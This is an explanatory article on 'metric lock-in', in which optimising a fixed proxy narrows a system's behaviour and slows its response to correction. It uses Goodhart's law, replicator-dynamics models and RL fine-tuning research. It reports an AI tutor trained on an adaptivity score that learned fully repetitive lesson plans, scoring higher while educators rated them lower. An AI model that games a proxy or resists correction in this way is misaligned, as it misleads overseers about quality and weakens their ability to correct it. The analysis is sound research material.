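# Metric lock-in: how optimising a fixed measure can reduce variety and responsiveness to correction

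## What metric lock-in is

Metric lock-in is a state that a person, organisation or computer program can reach after optimising one fixed measure for a long time. The system stops trying alternatives, and its behaviour changes slowly or not at all when somebody corrects or replaces the measure. For example, a woman buys a step counter to get healthier. Over a few months she finds that walking a flat loop near her house adds the most steps to her day, and she drops cycling and swimming because neither adds any. Then a doctor tells her that her knees need rest and that she should swim. By now her pool membership has lapsed and the evening walk is a habit, so she keeps walking and records her highest monthly step count yet.

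Most of the research that bears on this concerns machine learning, where each part of the story has a counterpart that can be measured.

### The basic terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the goal people care about. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when maximising proxies does harm, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. A *fixed metric* is a proxy whose definition stays the same throughout the optimisation. The woman's step count was a fixed metric. If a coach had revised her targets every month according to how she felt, they would still have been a proxy, but not a fixed one.

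A *policy* gives the probability that a system will choose each possible action in a given situation (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). For a language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next fragments. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently scores best.

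*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If option *i* has probability $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. With two options at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. At 90% and 10% it is 0.47 bits, at 99% and 1% it is 0.08, and when one option is certain it is zero. A policy at 99% and 1% still produces its less likely option, but only about once in a hundred tries. Researchers speak of *entropy collapse* when a policy's entropy falls rapidly during training and the policy rarely produces alternatives afterwards. Two cautions apply to the number. It carries no information about quality, since 90/10 in favour of the worse option has the same entropy as 90/10 in favour of the better one. It also depends on what one counts as an option: a model may vary its wording a good deal and still solve every problem by the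 same method.

*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes outputs more likely when they receive more reward than the alternatives tried. An output that never occurs can't receive any reward. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already been trained. *Feedback responsiveness* is how far and how fast behaviour changes after a new corrective signal, for a given amount of data or training. A fair comparison has to hold that amount fixed, because almost any system will eventually change with enough training. *Plasticity* is a narrower notion, the speed at which a trained network learns something new from further training.

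### Three tests

"Metric lock-in" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. As a working definition, a system is in metric lock-in when optimising a fixed metric has narrowed its behaviour so far that new corrective signals change that behaviour only slowly or not at all. A system must meet three conditions to fit this definition.

In metric lock-in, the system has lost variety, meaning that it spreads its choices over fewer options than it did before the optimisation. It has also become less responsive, so the same amount of the same corrective signal changes its behaviour less than it would have before. The metric reflects neither loss, which explains why the state persists. If the score dropped whenever variety dropped, further optimisation would tend to restore the variety. A score can easily lack that property. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and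 Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) reports an AI tutor whose score rose while its lesson plans shrank to one repeated set of choices.

Loss of variety and loss of responsiveness need separate evidence, because either can occur without the other. A policy can produce a narrow range of outputs and still change quickly when corrected, or it can produce varied outputs and not respond to feedback, as a random number generator does. Variety can be measured from a sample of outputs, but measuring responsiveness requires changing the feedback signal and observing how the policy responds. A study that documents only one of the losses therefore supports only part of the definition.

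The nearest published use of "lock-in" is narrower. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scores better on a small set of test questions. If the loop reuses the same questions in every round, the current version was selected partly for its luck on those questions, and a slightly better rewrite without that luck can score lower and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 questions, the current version's score overstated its accuracy on other questions by 13.6 points more than the starting version's had. With 256 questions, the difference was 1.7 points. Their experiments do not isolate how much of the later resistance to change this mechanism causes. It also differs from a loss of variety, because the loop keeps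 producing rewrites but rejects them.

### Goodhart's law, and how it differs

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, group this and several related "laws" under the name *proxy failure*, meaning that the proxy diverges from the goal, though often only partly.

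*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, when the wind exceeds what an anemometer can record, the reading stops tracking the damage. In the causal kind, the intervention itself breaks the relation. For example, if wind speeds are used to choose sites for a large number of windmills, the windmills may slow the wind. The adversarial kind involves other people pursuing their own goals. In a story that may be apocryphal, residents of colonial India bred cobras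 to collect the bounty on dead ones.

All four describe how a score and a goal diverge. Metric lock-in instead concerns what happens to the optimiser's ability to change. Either problem can occur without the other.

Hanoi's rat bounty of 1902 is an example of proxy failure without lock-in. French officials, afraid of plague, paid for each dead rat, and when the corpses became a nuisance they paid one cent per tail instead. According to John and colleagues, rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the payments ended, the breeders released their animals and the rat population surged. The number of tails handed in was close to useless as a measure of progress against rats. But residents kept finding new tactics, and they adjusted promptly whenever officials changed or ended the payments.

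People can stop looking for alternatives even when the metric is sound, as some London Underground commuters had before a two-day strike in February 2014. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters through it. Some had made the identical journey on all ten working days before the strike. Within this group, the share making a different journey eight days after the strike ended was between 1.2 and 5.4 percentage points higher among those it had disrupted than among the rest.

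The estimates differ because they use different ways of deciding whom the strike disrupted. Larcom and colleagues favour the top figure, but it counts everybody who left their usual route on the strike days, for whatever reason. Counting only people whose first or last station closed gives 2.6 points, but misses anyone whose interchange was shut. On either count, some commuters gave up their usual journey once they had tried another. Journey time is a fair but incomplete measure of what a commuter wants, and these people had no journey times for the routes they had never taken. This is a mild case of lock-in. The loss of variety is clear, but the only sign of lost responsiveness is indirect, namely that people who could have tried the other route on any morning did so when their own was closed.

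### Convergence and the entrenchment of values

Learning should often end in a single answer. In standard reinforcement learning, as Karwowski and colleagues note, at least one of the best policies always picks a single action in each situation, so zero entropy is not a fault in itself. A program that has learned to answer "4" to "2 + 2" need not keep trying "5". Designers who want to keep a policy from settling can reward variety by replacing the reward $R$ with $R + \alpha H$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and a larger $\alpha$ encourages more variety. Convergence is harmless if the behaviour would change again once the reward changed, but until the reward changes, a converged policy can look exactly like a locked-in one.

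"Lock-in" also has an older meaning that concerns whole societies. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use it for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs holds a dominant and lasting position while the alternatives fade. They trace the danger to a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) separates this "value lock-in" from "reward lock-in", where interaction with an AI system keeps a single person's preferences artificially in place. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a loop that runs through institutions as well as users may be harder to escape than the individual kind. These papers all describe people's beliefs or preferences getting stuck, whereas in metric lock-in the optimised system gets stuck, which can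 happen in a laboratory with no users. Both can occur together when a narrowed system also shapes what its users want.

### What happens when the fixed metric leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens in a simple model when a fixed, incomplete proxy is optimised indefinitely. The world has $L$ attributes, and people's true utility $U$ rises with each of them. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so only states $s$ with $C(s) \leq 0$ are possible, where $C$ is a cost function that also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

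If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts, and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The figures below show one possible path, with none of the four allowed to fall below zero.

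| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and true utility rise together. Past the even split, each further gain in the proxy lowers true utility, but the turning point can't be detected from the proxy alone. The theorem applies whatever the missing attributes are, and variety in a system's own behaviour can be one of them. If maintaining that variety uses resources and the metric doesn't reward it, optimisation reduces it along with everything else the metric omits.

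Their main theorem goes further and gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee compactness. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy has a sufficiently low minimum. Then, for any given level of utility, a robot that maximises the proxy leaves people at or below that level. This holds for every continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it counts. Without compactness, the result fails for some proxies.

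Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong as a condition for harm. It is too weak because the theorem shows that optimisation would be ruinous if some floor were low enough, and real floors may not be. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy counts only happiness. If they start with 2 of each, full optimisation ends at about 4.25 happiness and 0 beauty, which is slightly better than the starting total of 4. If they start with 3 of each, the same endpoint is a clear loss. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation does harm. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value, and a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get.

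Neth proposes two replacements. Under *Minimal Balance*, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor in the best possible states, so no state that maximises the proxy is the best one available. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today and any possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. If so, a process that settles at the proxy's maximum must end below its starting point. The recommender in the table meets both conditions because, with diversity at zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, and the starting total was 18. This seems the better account, since it ties the harm to facts about the present state and does not require losses that can grow without limit. Like the original, it concerns the long run and does not specify how soon the decline sets in.

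Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the robot's proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and build a new proxy from the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources used. As long as the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can react, each replacement raises true utility until the attributes that matter most are equally pressing. Neth objects that choosing the new proxy requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, which is what proxies are meant to avoid. A more modest rule is to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense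 of whether things are getting better or worse, but even that may be hard to judge when effects are delayed.

Both versions of the remedy also depend on the robot taking up each new proxy immediately and at full speed, as it does in the model, however long it has spent on the old one. A system in metric lock-in does not do this, because the behaviour that the new proxy would reward has become rare.

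## A model with three options: why narrowing slows correction

When a system has almost stopped producing some behaviour, a new metric that rewards it has few instances to reinforce. A small mathematical model shows how much this slows correction. The model has a list of options, a score for each, and a learner that shifts probability towards the higher scores. The learner faces the same situation repeatedly and retains only its current probabilities. Unlike a real neural network, it can't lose plasticity as it trains, so any slowness in the model comes from the probabilities alone.

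### Why one option takes all the probability

Suppose option $i$ has score $r_i$ and the policy chooses it with probability $p_i$. The average score is

$$\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i .$$

Let $r^*$ be the highest score on the list. Because the probabilities add up to one, the policy falls short of $r^*$ by

$$r^* - \bar r = \sum_i p_i\,(r^* - r_i).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the shortfall is zero only when every option scoring below $r^*$ has probability zero. If there is a single best option, the average is highest when that option has all the probability, even if another option scores nearly as well. For example, if the two best options score 1 and 0.8, each percentage point of probability moved from the best to the second lowers the average by 0.002, and the average includes no offsetting term for keeping an alternative in reserve. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), a paper on training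 language models, describes the maximum geometrically as a corner of the set of possible policies, or a whole face of it when several options tie for best.

### The update rule and the variance identity

A learner doesn't jump to the corner. In the model, it moves there according to the rule

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $t$ measures the amount of training. Options that score above the average gain probability and the others lose it. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, with $p_i$ as a type's share of a population and $r_i$ as its fitness. The factor $p_i$ is there because only existing members reproduce, and it has the same effect on a learner: a rare option grows slowly in absolute terms however good it is, and an option at exactly zero never returns.

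The solution is

$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}},$$

so the odds of one option against another change by a factor of $e^{r_i - r_j}$ in each unit of time.

To find how fast the average score rises, differentiate it while the scores stay fixed, and substitute the rule:

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i r_i \frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_i p_i r_i (r_i - \bar r) = \sum_i p_i r_i^2 - \bar r^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

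The average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a version of this proof and traces the idea to the biologist Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 equated a population's gain in fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. Baez points out that the equality holds only in special cases, such as constant fitness. Changes in the scores would also move the average, but a fixed metric keeps the scores constant. If the metric is replaced, the average jumps, and the equality then holds for the new scores.

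Variance therefore limits how fast the learner can improve, and narrowing reduces it. This does no harm under the old metric, because a policy whose scores barely vary usually has almost nothing left to gain. Once a new metric replaces the old one, the rate of improvement depends on how much the *new* scores vary under the *old* policy. That variance can be close to zero even when the possible gain is large.

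### A change of metric

Options A, B and C score 1, 0.8 and 0, and start equally likely. C disappears quickly. B scores nearly as well as A, so its odds against A fall by only about 18% per unit of time (a factor of $e^{-0.2}$). At some point the metric changes, and A, B and C score 0.2, 1 and 0. The table compares three possible times for this change.

| Time of the change | Probability of B | Entropy (bits) | Average under the old metric | Initial rate of improvement under the new metric |
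|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.6 | 0.187 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.9964 | 0.0113 |
| 50 | 0.000045 | 0.0007 | 0.99999 | 0.000029 |

With C gone, the variance of the new scores is $0.8^2\,p_A p_B$, which gives the last two rates. Between times 20 and 50, the rate falls by a factor of about 390, while the old metric rises by only 0.004. Those 30 units of training would look flat on a chart of the score, so someone deciding when to stop would have no reason to think they mattered. Stopping at time 20 would have sacrificed almost nothing under the old metric and left the policy far more able to change.

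### Delay or lock-in

The factor of 390 overstates the delay, because B's odds against A grow exponentially under the new metric, by a factor of $e^{0.8}$ per unit of time. B draws level with A 5 units after a change at time 20, and 12.5 units after a change at time 50. In general the delay is a quarter of the time spent on the old metric, because the new gap between A and B is four times as large as the old one and favours B.

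Earlier training still greatly reduces the effect of a fixed amount of correction. After 5 units of the new metric, a learner with no earlier training chooses B 98% of the time. A learner that spent 20 units on the old metric chooses it 50% of the time, and one that spent 50 units chooses it 0.25% of the time. But a system that needs one hour of correction for every four hours of earlier training can still be corrected, and exact updates of this kind always complete the correction eventually. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), which studies models that learn from agreement among their own answers, cites similar results for policy gradient methods, the standard family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. These methods eventually reach the best policy, but their speed can depend strongly on the starting point.

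The policy gradient usually acts on logits, numbers $\phi_i$ that the model converts into probabilities by the softmax formula $p_i = e^{\phi_i}/\sum_j e^{\phi_j}$. The gradient of the average score with respect to a logit is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. The replicator rule moves each logit by $r_i - \bar r$ alone, so the extra factor of $p_i$ makes the ordinary gradient even slower on rare options. A variant called the natural gradient removes this factor and, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes, recovers the replicator equation. In the example, an ordinary gradient starting from the policy of time 50 needs about 13,800 units before B draws level, while the replicator rule needs 12.5. The ordinary gradient would also have taken tens of thousands of units to reach so lopsided a policy, so the delay is again a fraction of the earlier training,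 though long in absolute terms.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show the difference in a game of matching pennies. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner has a third action that always loses. The learner sees every action's payoff in each round, so it doesn't need to explore. They measured regret, the gap between the learner's total payoff and that of the best single action in hindsight. Regret grew in proportion to the length of the game under the ordinary softmax gradient, but stayed constant under Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to the replicator rule in discrete steps. Their remedy changes one line of the training code so that the update bypasses the softmax. How quickly a narrowed policy recovers therefore depends partly on the algorithm and can't be inferred from the policy's entropy alone.

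All of this assumes that the learner receives the score of every option at every moment. A language model has far too many possible outputs for that, so it learns from the ones it samples. At time 20, a learner that samples draws B about once in 56 tries. At time 50, it needs about 22,000 draws on average to get B once, and until then it has no evidence that B now scores 1. This assumes that A's fall from 1 to 0.2 doesn't itself change how the learner chooses, which is true when the learner compares each output only with others from the same batch.

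Many current methods work like that. They draw a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and reward those that beat the group's average. If all the outputs get the same score, none beats the average and the group contributes nothing. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this for right-or-wrong scoring as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one output is right. With groups of 16, and B as the right answer, about 75% of groups are uninformative at time 20 and 99.93% at time 50, when only one group in nearly 1,400 is useful. If training ends before a useful group is drawn, the correction never starts.

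### A greedy learner

A much simpler learner can get stuck permanently without a long period of narrowing. It tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so B is the better choice, with an average reward of 0.7.

With probability 0.3, B yields 0 on its first trial. Its average is then 0 and A's is 0.5, so the learner picks A, receives exactly 0.5, and picks A again. B's average stays at 0 because the learner never tries B again. B can also do well at first, then fall below A's average after a run of zeros. If the learner breaks ties in B's favour, the total probability that it permanently stops choosing B is 3/7, or about 0.43.

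Raising B's reward to 100 at this point would not change the policy, which has zero entropy and zero variance. No further experience can change it either, so this is lock-in in the strict sense. A learner that chose at random in 1% of rounds would return to B about once every 200 rounds. The policy gradient falls between these two cases. Its softmax never sets a probability to exactly zero, but a probability of 0.000045 can have the same effect within a limited number of draws.

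### Vanishing gradients in language models

A language model's policy comes out of millions or billions of shared parameters, so the variance identity does not carry over exactly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove an inequality that plays a similar role. For a given input, let $V$ be the model's average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. Then

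$$\lVert \nabla V \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens (text fragments) and $\gamma$ is a bound on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The left side is the size of the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the model.

The proof splits the outputs into those whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the average and those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far group has probability at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, so it contributes at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The near group contributes at most $2L\gamma c$, because its rewards differ little from the average. Setting $c = \sigma^{2/3}$ gives the result. The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low. It is loose for long outputs because it is proportional to $L$, so the evidence that the effect matters in practice has to come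 from the experiments.

In controlled experiments, Razin and colleagues trained small image and sentence-pair classifiers to spread their probability evenly over several labels for each example. They then rewarded a single label, which for some examples lay outside that set. With so few labels, they could compute the exact gradient, so sampling error could not explain the results. Reinforcement learning worked well when the classifier already used the rewarded label. When it did not, training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even when the starting reward was fairly high. Supervised training, which shows the model the right label, quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds of example. The experiment is close to the three-option model after a change of metric, when the system has learned one set of answers and the reward favours another.

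They also tested two language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Both models are small by 2026 standards. In three of the datasets, many inputs had low average reward and almost no variation in reward. On one of these, the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training. Raising the learning rate, making sampling more random and adding an entropy bonus did not help. A higher learning rate enlarges every input's contribution to the update, so inputs with vanishing gradients still contribute very little compared with the rest.

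The lack of variation in these datasets arose because the tasks differed from the models' pretraining text, not because optimising an earlier metric had narrowed the models. The study therefore supports the claim that low reward variance slows learning, but it does not test whether optimisation produces low variance. Evidence for that has to come from models whose entropy collapses during reinforcement learning. Low reward variance is also a broader condition than low entropy, because the gradient vanishes whenever all of a model's answers to a prompt score the same, even if the answers themselves vary widely.

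In a follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), an overlapping team, Razin, Wang and colleagues, trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, programs that score outputs in place of human judges. One reward model ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, and training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models that spread their scores further apart. In the first epoch, or pass through the data, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own outputs, though the comparison involved only a handful of rewards. A corrected metric can thus rank every output correctly and still improve a system slowly if it barely separates the outputs that the system currently produces.

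### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

In practice, developers often don't maximise the average score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outputs, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, give the known optimum:

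$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

This policy gives some probability to everything the reference could produce, so the argument that one option takes all the probability fails for this objective. This is a good objection to any claim that reinforcement learning must end in a single answer.

How much variety survives depends on $\beta$. The formula has the same form as the solution of the replicator equation, with $1/\beta$ in place of $t$. If the reference in the three-option example is the even starting policy, a learner penalised with $\beta = 0.05$ ends at the policy that unpenalised training reached at time 20, where B's probability is 0.018. With $\beta = 0.02$, it ends at the policy unpenalised training would reach at time 50, and with $\beta = 0.01$, B's probability is about two in a billion.

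In this model, a sufficiently strong penalty limits the delay in correction while barely lowering the old score. With $\beta = 0.05$, the score falls by 0.0036. If the metric changes, exact replicator-style updates bring B level with A within about 4.5 units, however long the earlier training lasted, because the penalty stops B's odds from shrinking past a certain point. Without the penalty, the delay grows with every unit of earlier training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the penalty only opposes a pressure that the average score itself creates, so developers must tune it carefully. They would instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the policy settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example, A would end at 0.56 and B at 0.44. The old average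 would then be 0.91 instead of 1, a much larger loss than under the penalty.

### Options that tie

If A and B both score 1, every division of probability between them is optimal, so optimising a fixed metric gives no reason to drop either. The replicator rule never changes their initial odds relative to each other. The penalised optimum also preserves their relative odds under the reference.

The ordinary softmax gradient can change the odds between two tied options. Sinha and colleagues derive that the logarithm of the odds between options $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $a_i$ is option $i$'s score minus the average. As long as some worse option keeps the average below 1, the likelier of two tied options gains on the other. Sampling adds noise. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes sampled natural-gradient updates as replicator drift plus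 random motion, and this drift favours neither of two tied options.

Ties in reward preserve variety much less well in sampled training than in theory. Li and colleagues simulated the effect of sampling on ties with 300 possible responses. Two groups of responses earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned nothing. Even when the two groups started with identical probability, their probabilities drifted apart, generally faster when the learner drew fewer samples per update. In a further 900 runs, which included unequal starts and a weak penalty, 92.4% reached a point within 1,000 updates where one rewarded group was so rare that the expected number of samples from it was below one per update. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 updates.

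### Showing the answer

Reinforcement learning can reward B only after the model produces it. In supervised training, a person or another program supplies B as an example, and training raises its probability directly. The gradient on B's logit is then $1 - p_B$, which is largest when B is rare. Starting from the policy at time 50, supervised training brings B level with A in about 5.5 units, compared with 13,800 for the ordinary reward gradient. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for a simple linear classifier. Reinforcement learning takes time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$ to classify an example correctly, while supervised training takes at most order $\ln(1/\sigma)$.

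Their benchmark results support this. On the NarrativeQA training inputs, reinforcement learning reached a reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after a supervised phase. A smaller supervised phase was often enough. On some datasets, using 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the supervised steps led to 96% of the reward reached after a full supervised phase.

Training on stored examples can also preserve alternatives. Li and colleagues store varied correct solutions from the original model and train on a solution again whenever the model has become less likely to produce it than it was at the start. On six mathematics tests, a model with half a billion parameters then found a correct answer within eight attempts 46.9% of the time, against 45.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed. The gain is modest, and the method can restore only solutions the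 original model could produce.

The kind of lock-in seen in the three-option model is therefore a risk mainly where correction comes as a score. Often a score is the only form of correction available, because people can recognise a better answer without being able to write one.

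## An AI tutor fine-tuned on a score of adaptivity

Teachers can often recognise a poor lesson plan without being able to write a rule for good ones, but developers who want to score thousands of plans automatically need a rule. A common choice is a rubric that scores each teaching decision separately and averages the results. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz built such a score and used it as a training target for an AI tutor.

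### The index

The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index is designed to measure how well a tutor fits its teaching to the learner. The tutor reads an invented story of 80 to 120 words about a learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five choices, each from four options: the complexity of the content, the mental work the learner will do (the "cognitive task"), the support on offer, the way the learner takes part, and the approach to the subject. A plan therefore contains 25 choices. The tutor also writes a short description of each choice, but this does not affect the score.

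The scores depend on five conditions in the story: the learner's prior knowledge, their stage of learning, the setting (guided, collaborative or independent), the level of the goal and the type of subject. The researchers used learning theories to draw up tables that give each option a value between −1 and 1 under each condition. A decision's score is the mean of the two or three values that apply to it.

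Suppose a learner is at the skill-building stage and wants to remember or understand something. For the cognitive task, the tables give these values:

| Option | Value for the stage | Value for the goal | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation building | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Iterative practice | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Contextual bridging | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Connective synthesis | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

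A teacher might begin by building a mental picture of the topic, spend the next three activities on practice, and finish by connecting the idea to a new context. This plan averages 0.40 on this decision, compared with 0.75 for five rounds of practice.

The same thing happens with every decision. If $a_{tk}$ is the option chosen for decision $k$ in activity $t$, $c$ is the description of the learner, and $s_k$ is the score from the tables, the index is

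$$\frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k(a_{tk}, c).$$

The description $c$ is the same for all five activities, so the index scores each one as if the learner had learned nothing from the earlier ones. Also, no term involves two activities at once. The best option for the first activity is therefore best for the other four, and repeating it gives the maximum. The average here is over places in a plan rather than random draws, but it favours a single option for the same reason as in the three-option model. Better values in the tables would not prevent the problem, because the argument doesn't depend on them.

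The index does not favour repetition when options tie. If the learner in the example wanted to evaluate or create something, practice and synthesis would both score 0.25, and alternating between them would score as well as repeating one. The researchers' training plans repeat one option throughout, so wherever options tied, the repetition came from how the researchers broke the tie, not from the index.

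### Measuring repetition

Two further measures, not used in training, detect what the index can't. The *repetition rate* of a decision is the share of the five activities that use its most common option, and a plan's rate is the average over its five decisions. With five activities and only four options, at least two activities must match, so the rate runs from 0.4 to 1. The other measure is the entropy of the same five choices, which can reach 1.92 bits.

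Neither measure accounts for order, so a sensible progression and a shuffled version of it score the same. They also don't measure differences between learners, so a tutor that gave everyone the same varied plan would get a good repetition rate.

### The experiment

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, first planned lessons for 2,000 invented learners and averaged 0.29 on the index. Its weights are private, so the researchers trained a different model, Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-32B. They took 589 learners from the groups where Gemini had scored worst, wrote each learner a plan with the highest possible index, and trained Qwen to reproduce those plans. The descriptions in these plans came from a bank of 100 stock phrases that never mentioned the learner.

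Qwen was trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the index affected it only through the choice of examples. It did not try out plans and receive scores for them. The experiment can therefore show what a high-scoring plan looks like and what happens to a tutor trained on such plans, but not whether a tutor that searched for a high score itself would end up behaving the same way. The three-option model gives a reason to expect that it would.

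Thirty-one educators, all with a degree in education and enrolled in a graduate programme on AI and education, rated plans from 1 to 5 in two rounds several weeks apart. In the first round, they saw Gemini's plans for 38 learners, the 30 with the lowest index and the 8 with the highest. In the second, they saw the tuned Qwen's plans for the 30 and the same Gemini plans for the other 8. The educators did not know about the index or which plans had changed.

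Replacing Gemini's plans with the fine-tuned Qwen's changes the model as well as the training. To separate the two effects, the researchers had the untuned Qwen plan lessons for the same 30 learners. Its index was 0.059 against Gemini's 0.051, and its repetition rate was 0.481 against 0.483. The change of model therefore does not explain the rise in the index or the repetition. This comparison is a weaker control for the ratings, because no educator rated the untuned Qwen's plans, and two models can match on both measures but still differ in ways a teacher would notice.

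### The score and the ratings

In the table below, "before" means Gemini for the 38 rated cases and the untuned Qwen for the 200 learners who appeared in neither the training nor the ratings.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 30 targeted cases | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Educators' rating, 30 targeted cases | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' rating, 8 unchanged cases | 4.39 | 4.51 |
| Repetition rate, 30 targeted cases | 0.48 | 1.00 |
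| Index, 200 unseen learners | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive-task score, 200 unseen learners | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The educators had probably not become stricter, because their ratings of the eight unchanged cases stayed steady. Every plan the tuned model produced was fully repetitive, including all 200 for the unseen learners.

Some educators noticed the repetition. When educators were asked for the weakest aspect of a corrected plan, they complained of monotony in 19% to 25% of the answers that two people coded by hand, compared with at most 3% for the original plans. Educators who mentioned monotony rated the corrected plans 2.2 on average. Those who didn't rated them 3.2, still far below the original plans' average of 4.46. Either the repetition also bothered people who didn't mention it, or something else was wrong with the plans.

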